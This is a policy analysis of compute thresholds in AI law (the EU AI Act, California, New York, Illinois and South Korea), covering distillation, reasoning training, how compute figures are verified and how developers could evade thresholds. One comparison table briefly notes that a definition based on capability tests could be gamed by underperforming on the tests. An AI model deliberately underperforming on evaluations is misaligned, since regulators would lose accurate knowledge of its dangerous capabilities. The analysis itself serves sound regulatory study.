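In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If the larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the smaller one 5 × 10^24, the smaller one stays below the threshold under the guidelines, however capable it is. Counting the larger model's compute would be no better, because every small model that learned from it would then exceed the threshold, and the total would reflect how the model was made more than what it can do. Distilled models are one reason the correlation between compute and capability has weakened.

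Auxiliary models help with training but are not part of the product. An example is a model that grades answers so that another model can learn which kinds people prefer. Erben and colleagues estimate that the final preference training of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 100,000 times less than Llama's original training. This training raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.2. The researchers call that gain marginal, but they warn that techniques using so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk. Their compute would be too small to register under any plausible counting rule.

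### Checking the figure

A regulator has to catch companies that underreport their training compute and companies that report nothing. To catch underreporting, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing independent estimates. Estimates based on hardware and on parameters should roughly agree, and both should fit the energy consumption that the Act requires providers to document. The comparison takes few resources and the Commission can already request the information, but it can't catch a company that invents a consistent set of numbers.

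Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. Heim and Koessler had this kind of outside check in mind. The JRC study, which Heim co-wrote, is more cautious. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need cooperation from other governments, especially that of the United States. A developer could split its training between several cloud companies. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the provider's records are hardly independent.

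To find runs that nobody declared, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must, or keep a map of the world's large computing clusters. Protecting whistleblowers would help with both problems. Erben and colleagues also propose investigating any model whose benchmark scores are suspiciously high for its declared compute. That method relies on the correlation between compute and capability, which is itself in question. An unexpectedly high score may mean that the developer hid part of the training or that it trained the model efficiently.

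The Commission can verify a declared figure fairly well if the developer is honest but careless, and less well if it is determined to cheat. Tax returns have the same limitation, and governments still find income tax useful. Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive checking to remain limited without new laws or international agreements.

### The case for using compute anyway

Heim and Koessler argue that no better proxy for risk than compute is both easy to measure and available early enough for a first filter. They do not claim that compute measures risk well.

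The evidence for the correlation is strongest for a model's general ability. A plot of 231 language models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, shows that those with more training compute generally predict text better. Compute also helps to forecast average performance over many tasks, though Erben and colleagues call that correlation weak. Compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly, and the dangers that worry regulators, such as help with a cyberattack, depend on particular abilities. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that refinement and other enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

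Better algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given capability, but compute can still identify the leading models. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. As long as that continues, the models trained with the most compute will tend to be among the most capable. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability. They say the approach would become invalid if companies stopped training bigger models and instead improved existing ones with little extra compute, since capability could then rise while training compute stayed the same. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

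Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares small developers without measuring their size. But that protection shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues say that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost under $4 million at the end of 2026, an amount many start-ups can afford.

The EU's design largely works as a first filter, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the results of its own evaluations determine most of what it must do next. It is more burdensome than a pure notification rule, because a company that crosses the threshold owes all the duties at once and must keep performing them while the Commission considers its objection.

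### How many models, and where to put the line

Counts of the models above 10^25 FLOP vary because most developers don't publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance news site, gave Epoch AI's count as 12 notable models in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a second-hand count of more than 30. The two figures probably cover different sets of models, since developers would not have trained that many new ones in a month. In 2025, Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project the total for three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. A forecast that wide is of little use to a regulator that plans to examine each model closely, but even its low end is above the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend.

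They advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and to review it twice a year. One option was to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments were also calling for an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis, the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Act's text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25, although lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

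Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute used to train them. At four- to five-fold growth a year, a threshold set in late 2023 would need to be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026 to keep its position relative to the leading models. If it is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, it should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that capability.

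Article 3(64) supports the first purpose, since it defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when others overtake it. One that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026, unless society has since built up defences. Erben and colleagues accept this and would leave it to the Commission to designate such models. That makes sense only if the Commission is willing and able to designate models one by one, and a higher threshold would leave it many more to consider.

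### ESM3, a model below the line

ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, shows how difficult designation could be. Training the largest version took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A model that designs useful proteins might also help to design harmful ones, and a specialised model can be among the best in its field with far less compute than a chatbot needs. The US government recognised this in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 used about ten times the lower threshold.

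The case for designating ESM3 under the AI Act is based on Annex XIII, whose criterion on inputs and outputs mentions biological sequences and refers to separate capability thresholds for each type of data. On that reading, the Commission could compare ESM3 with other biological models without having to assess whether it can match a chatbot at law or programming.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. It exceeds the guidelines' 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it generates proteins rather than language, images or video, so it fails the other half of the test. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that show "significant generality", and ESM3 can work with a protein's sequence, structure and function, which is a wide range of tasks by a biologist's standards. But the Commission's examples of models that are too narrow include one for weather patterns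 and physical systems, and a protein model looks similar. The Commission can change the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but Article 51 itself contains the restriction to general-purpose models. If ESM3 is not one, no change to the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the Annex would bring it in.

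## The 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws

ESM3 exceeded the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations that *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set for biological models. President Joe Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three state AI laws that followed revived the biological threshold, but California, New York and Illinois now use the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations to define a "frontier model".

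The 10^26 figure began as a placeholder in Biden's order, which told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly. The figure applied only until the Secretary did so. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from August 2026, finds no strong technical basis for it. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

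### SB 1047 and the veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed heavy duties at the same threshold. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

Legislators rewrote the definition of a covered model during 2024. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, included any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. The second clause would have covered Wren, the hypothetical model that performed well with little training compute. Wren's developer would have had to estimate the model's benchmark results to find out whether the law applied.

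By July a cost condition had replaced the clause in the bill, so a model had to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, pointed out that 10^26 FLOP then cost roughly $100 million, which made the two conditions about equivalent. (Heim and Koessler's $70 million assumed cheaper chip rental.) If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Erben and colleagues estimate, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP after two years and 3.3 × 10^26 after four. The cost condition would therefore have raised the compute threshold without any new legislation. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes the same effect.

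The bill that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. It would have let a state agency change the compute figures by regulation from 2027.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill on two main grounds. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Its standards also did not depend on how people used a system, so strict rules applied to even the most basic functions of a large model. ESM3 supports the point about specialised models. But the veto message proposed no measure to replace compute. It referred to risk analyses by state agencies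 and to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still writing. Legislators had already removed the benchmark clause, which would have answered part of the objection.

### One definition in three states

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. This number was easier to accept because it triggered much lighter obligations. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and it does not require audits or a shutdown capability.

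*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, so a protein model probably doesn't qualify, however much compute it used. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

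California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California thus uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must assess dangerous capabilities, but each company sets its own capability thresholds in its framework.

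Legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage. They also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

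The version of New York's law that legislators first passed had more safeguards against obsolescence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a frontier model to exceed $100 million in compute cost as well as 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million. At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, $5 million pays for 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the main threshold. The distillation clause included a capability test, because it defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. But the law's duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a competitor's model for $6 million would have had no duties, so the clause mainly covered small models that big companies make from their own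 best ones.

The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped its cost floor and distillation clause in March 2026 in favour of California's wording. It will therefore cover cheaper models every year as computing prices fall, but it no longer covers small models that gain a frontier model's abilities through distillation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same definition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the law's main addition as an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether companies that accept they are large frontier developers have met their obligations, so a company that wrongly considers itself exempt isn't audited. The New York employment rule produced "null compliance" in the same way. New York's AI law partly addresses this by having the state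 publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it. Outsiders can then see that a company is missing, but they still have to know that it should be on the list.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also matches the state definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses SB 53's threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer. By that measure, France and Canada have none, because estimates place Mistral's and Cohere's models below the threshold.

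### Who can change the number

The laws differ from the 2023 order in how easily anyone can update them.

| Rule | Who reviews the compute threshold | Can the reviewer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce, regularly | Yes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, yearly from 2027 | Yes, by regulation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | No, it advises the legislature |
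| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | It recommends changes to the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency, yearly from 2029 | It recommends changes to the law |

California's review has the most detailed instructions. The California Department of Technology, which took public comments until June 2026, must consider whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria resemble three of the six questions for any measure. The department must also follow a federal definition if Congress adopts one that suits the law's purpose. If the House draft passed unchanged, that instruction would favour keeping 10^26.

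### What a revenue test catches

The state laws apply their heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test. A laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP before selling anything would meet only the compute threshold, so it would owe just the short report. A company with $20 billion in sales would meet the revenue test, but if it distilled its best model into a small one using 10^25 FLOP, the small model would fall below the compute threshold and the company would owe nothing for it.

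Adding a revenue threshold to the compute threshold limits the cost to smaller companies. SB 53's findings state an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company with $500 million in revenue can pay for a safety team. Revenue is also easy to check from company accounts, and the laws count affiliates, so a firm can't avoid the "large" label by moving its AI work into a subsidiary without sales. But revenue has little to do with danger. It also lags, because the laws use the previous calendar year's figure, so a company that passes $500 million in March isn't "large" until January. According to the same findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and California may then need another law.

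Revenue can also bring in companies that the laws were not aimed at. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba lets anyone download and modify. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count Alibaba's original training compute, it might technically become a large frontier developer without knowing it, since Alibaba did not disclose that figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but this exclusion doesn't settle whether the law covers a company that trains such a model further.

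If the law ignored the compute used to train the original model, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could fine-tune a powerful open model and offer it with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would sensibly exclude Airbnb, but it would replace a test that anyone can apply with one open to dispute. A start-up with a powerful model and under $500 million in revenue would still escape the heavier duties.

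### One model under different laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP. Its enforcement decree applies safety duties only to AI systems that took at least that much compute in total to train, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect many people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for handling safety incidents. Compute is a necessary condition in Korea, whereas in the EU it creates a presumption.

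Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it everywhere in early 2027. The table shows the company's legal obligations, and those it would have had under the definitions that legislators abandoned.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | Five times the 10^25 threshold |
| California, New York and Illinois | No frontier-model duties | Half of 10^26, whatever the revenue |
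| South Korea | No high-compute safety duties | Half of 10^26 |
| SB 1047, early version | Covered if it should match models above 10^26 | Benchmark clause |
| SB 1047, as passed | Covered if the compute went into fine-tuning a covered model | Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million |
| RAISE Act, original version | Covered if distilled from a frontier model | Compute cost above $5 million |

In the EU, the company has to notify the Commission and evaluate the model, though the company could argue that it is well behind the best models. In the United States, if the company added 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning after release, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply.

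Better algorithms complicate the comparison. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly approves of SB 53, warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about fivefold between October 2023 and the end of 2026. The chatbot's effective compute would then be about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, well above the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

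### The argument over replacing compute

In June 2026 the AI researcher Joshua Achiam argued that FLOP thresholds had always been bad policy and that duties should depend on the capability a developer can reasonably expect its model to have. Yo Shavit, another AI researcher, defended the thresholds because they exempt small models from testing. So did Shakeel Hashim, who had made the case in Transformer in 2024. Like Koessler and colleagues, Hashim would use compute to decide which models to test, and would restrict only those that prove dangerous. If the tests find nothing at one level of compute, regulators can raise the threshold. Hashim fears that without a threshold the law would require expensive evaluations of every new model, and that this would ruin start-ups and mostly test models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

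This objection is strong against a law that requires testing every model, but weaker against Achiam's standard, which requires a forecast. A start-up that trains a small customer-service model knows without testing that the model can't design a weapon. The cost would fall mainly on developers of fairly capable models, who might run tests or hire lawyers to show that their expectations were reasonable. SB 1047's early benchmark clause worked similarly, and Hashim was willing to accept something like it alongside compute, calling it "a bit of a fudge". The disagreement is therefore about whether compute should remain the main test.

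The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult industry and update the definition regularly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, already has a definition that changes as models improve. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Under such a definition, older models lose the label as better ones come into wide use, even though they may be just as dangerous as before, so CAISI would also need fixed capability levels for particular dangers.

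The table applies the six questions to the three approaches.

| Question | 10^26 threshold | Reasonably expected capability | Definition by CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track what matters? | Loosely | Better, if forecasts are sound | Well, for dangers that have good tests |
| Can anyone know before release? | Yes, before training | Yes, as a forecast | Yes, once there is a model to test |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, with data-centre records | Only by judging the forecast against later tests | Yes, with access to the model |
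| What does it cost? | Little | Little for small models, more for borderline ones | Most, for CAISI and developers |
| Can the maker game it? | Yes, by distilling or stopping just below | Yes, with low forecasts | Yes, by underperforming on tests |
| How fast does it become outdated? | Steadily, until legislators act | Slowly | Quickly, but CAISI can revise it |

The biggest problem with Achiam's standard is that it is hard for outsiders to check. A regulator can compare a compute figure with electricity use or billing records, but under Achiam's standard a developer could avoid the law by expecting little of its model. Courts do judge whether people acted reasonably, but usually after something has gone wrong. A compute threshold is easier to enforce in advance, although Hyperdimensional points out that a developer could split a training run among several data centres so that none of them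 handles enough of it to report. The developer would still be legally required to count the whole run.

CAISI's definition would track danger best, but it would depend on the federal government's continued interest. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department power to update the threshold, and that power lasted less than fifteen months. CAISI itself was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A threshold in a state statute is harder to improve but also harder to abolish. For duties as light as SB 53's, it is probably most practical to keep a compute threshold as the automatic trigger and add an expected-capability clause for models below it, as the early SB 1047 did. The clause would cover a model like Wren if its developer were honest about its expected capability, but regulators would still need their own tests to find developers who were not.

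### Rationing compute

Recent proposals to slow AI development use compute differently. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of its chips that a company uses to make AI more capable. Companies would log every job, publish how they divide their computing time, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. In one illustration, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Because the rule limits how compute is used, the count doesn't have to predict what any model can do. The difficulty is in classifying the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that "capabilities" compute is hard to define crisply, and an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable.

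## Reasoning, distilled and filtered models: similar compute, different capability

According to Epoch AI, when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and using more compute for it fairly reliably produced a better model. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, thought the link between compute and capability was too loose to base a law on. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her essay of that year for policymakers. Cleaner training data, refinement after pre-training, distillation, step-by-step reasoning, tools and better model designs can all raise capability with little or no extra training compute, so a small model may deserve more scrutiny than a large one.

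Much of the evidence at the time came from small models that outperformed larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23 with 8 billion outperformed BLOOM with 176 billion. These comparisons are limited because they count parameters, whereas training compute also depends on how much text a model processes, and because Falcon and BLOOM were older. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found on two benchmarks that more compute brings higher accuracy, but that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones with the same compute. A legislature could account for this improvement by revising its threshold. Hooker's critique is stronger if models released around the same time with similar compute also differ widely in capability, and reasoning models and distillation have since provided such cases.

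### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Researchers express better methods as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer can now use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP last year. Training has become 5 times as efficient, so a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP has 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in last year's terms.

To estimate the gain, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a line:

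capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a generation come from compute and can be used to estimate k, which averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. However, the estimates of k differed quite a lot between Llama generations, and the possible yearly reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold.

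The newest estimate, from February 2026, is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year when refinement after pre-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its overall forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

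The table applies these rates to a model that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, and assumes that each rate held for three years.

| Fall in compute per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP for the same capability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Older estimate for 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^22 |
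| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10^22 |
| 20× | MIRI | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 8 × 10^19 |

The Reason Foundation cites a doubling every 16 months, which is only 1.7-fold a year, slower than any rate in the table. At the tenfold rate, matching a model that the EU presumed to be among the world's best in 2023 would take 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that computing would cost about $7,000.

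A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to believe, and Ho has doubts too. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between two models whose designs are not very different. Better data may explain much of the gain. Developers now filter web text heavily, add text written by other models and spend billions on expert-made training material, and a count of training operations leaves out nearly all of that spending.

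Another explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the older LSTM design with 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves twofold at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold at 10^25. If most improvements work this way, someone who only wants to copy a 2023 model with less compute will save less than was measured in the largest runs.

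A direct comparison suggests a slower rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam. From this, Ho estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the 2023 model would need between 8 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP today. Even the upper end is only about an eighth of the EU's threshold.

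### Reasoning training

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In reasoning training, a model writes out long solutions to problems whose answers the developer can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably started from GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%.

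Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses such gains as equivalent increases in pre-training compute. Ho and Arden Berg plotted the GPQA scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve reaches o1's score at about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Other tests and pairs of models gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

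A legal threshold based on training compute reflects very little of the capability gained from reasoning training. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10% on reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. On tests like GPQA, the model might perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25.

The gain from reasoning depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph. It helps most where the developer can check answers automatically, because that gives a clear signal for training. Hacking suits this kind of training better than most work because the developer can check whether an attack got into the system.

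GPT-5 is a clearer problem for compute thresholds. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at coding, search and many other useful tasks. Each earlier GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5's pre-training would have taken 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to that pattern.

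OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because reasoning methods had made refinement more effective. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on refining it under the old approach. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of refinement would give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI was short of time, so it pushed refinement as far as it could on a smaller model. Its total spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used more computing. The laws count the compute that goes into a model and leave out most experiments, so the compute they count fell between the two models. A threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

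Epoch AI's figures suggest that developers have been improving existing models instead of training bigger ones, which Erben and colleagues had seen no sign of in 2025. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models were trained with less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. The biggest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' general capability began improving 90% faster in April 2024.

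Training compute should better reflect the capability gained through refinement as refinement grows. Refinement compute was growing about tenfold every four months, so if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, the two would be equal in eight months. After that, tripling refinement compute would substantially increase the total, and both the EU and the American states count refinement in that total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

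### Longer work on each request

A reasoning model also becomes more capable when it uses more compute on each answer, with no new training. It produces one token at a time, and each token becomes input for those that follow. If it has to answer at once, it must get the result in a few steps. With room for 100,000 tokens, it can break a problem into parts, try an approach and start again if it reaches a contradiction, applying the same parameters many more times.

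A model can also make several attempts at a task. If it breaks into a test network in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, and repeated attempts only help if there is a way to tell which one succeeded.

Ho and Berg separated the effects of training and longer thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that runs with or without "extended thinking". They compared both settings with the model's predecessor and found that the two effects contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about three. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens the model wrote by 10 to 20.

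Generating more tokens takes little compute compared with training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would use roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP to write 5 million tokens, the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues allowed on Humanity's Last Exam. That is about a ten-millionth of its training compute. Many customers can pay for a larger token budget on one important task, though few companies can afford a larger training run. *Beyond Training* gives a more extreme, hypothetical example, in which a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training for a single quick answer needs only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts and reason for longer.

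Tools also make models more capable without changing their parameters. Claude Code, for instance, gives Anthropic's models access to files and programs, which makes them much better at coding.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, whether by the same developer or another one. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training shows the model only the token that came next, while distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If a sentence begins "The patient's fever suggests an", the text might continue with "infection", but the teacher also gives "inflammation" a fair chance and "earthquake" almost none. The student therefore learns more from each example and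 needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. A developer who can't see the probabilities can train on the teacher's written answers instead.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. At the same compute ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every general threshold now in force. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Distillation is now routine, and Meta used the larger Behemoth to help train the small and medium Llama 4 models.

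A student model, however, is rarely much more capable than its teacher. A company whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make cheaper models of about the same ability, but not to match the capability that 10^26 FLOP would bring. Somebody must still train the large model, and a threshold can identify it. The gap in the law concerns the distilled models, especially when a different company makes them.

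Further training of an existing model affects the count similarly. *Thomson (2026)* reports a developer's calculation for such models, using the EU's hardware method. The larger model's total was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Continued pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning account for 85% of that total, so the original model's training can account for at most 15%.

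### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: the choice of training data

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but it was much weaker at hacking. When British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense, since a distilled model learns mostly what its teacher model demonstrates, and developers train commercial models to refuse many hacking requests.

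In October Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having much more reinforcement learning. This also made it better at hacking, and Moonshot decided to hold some of that ability back. The company planned to let anyone download the weights and said it did not want such a release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills.

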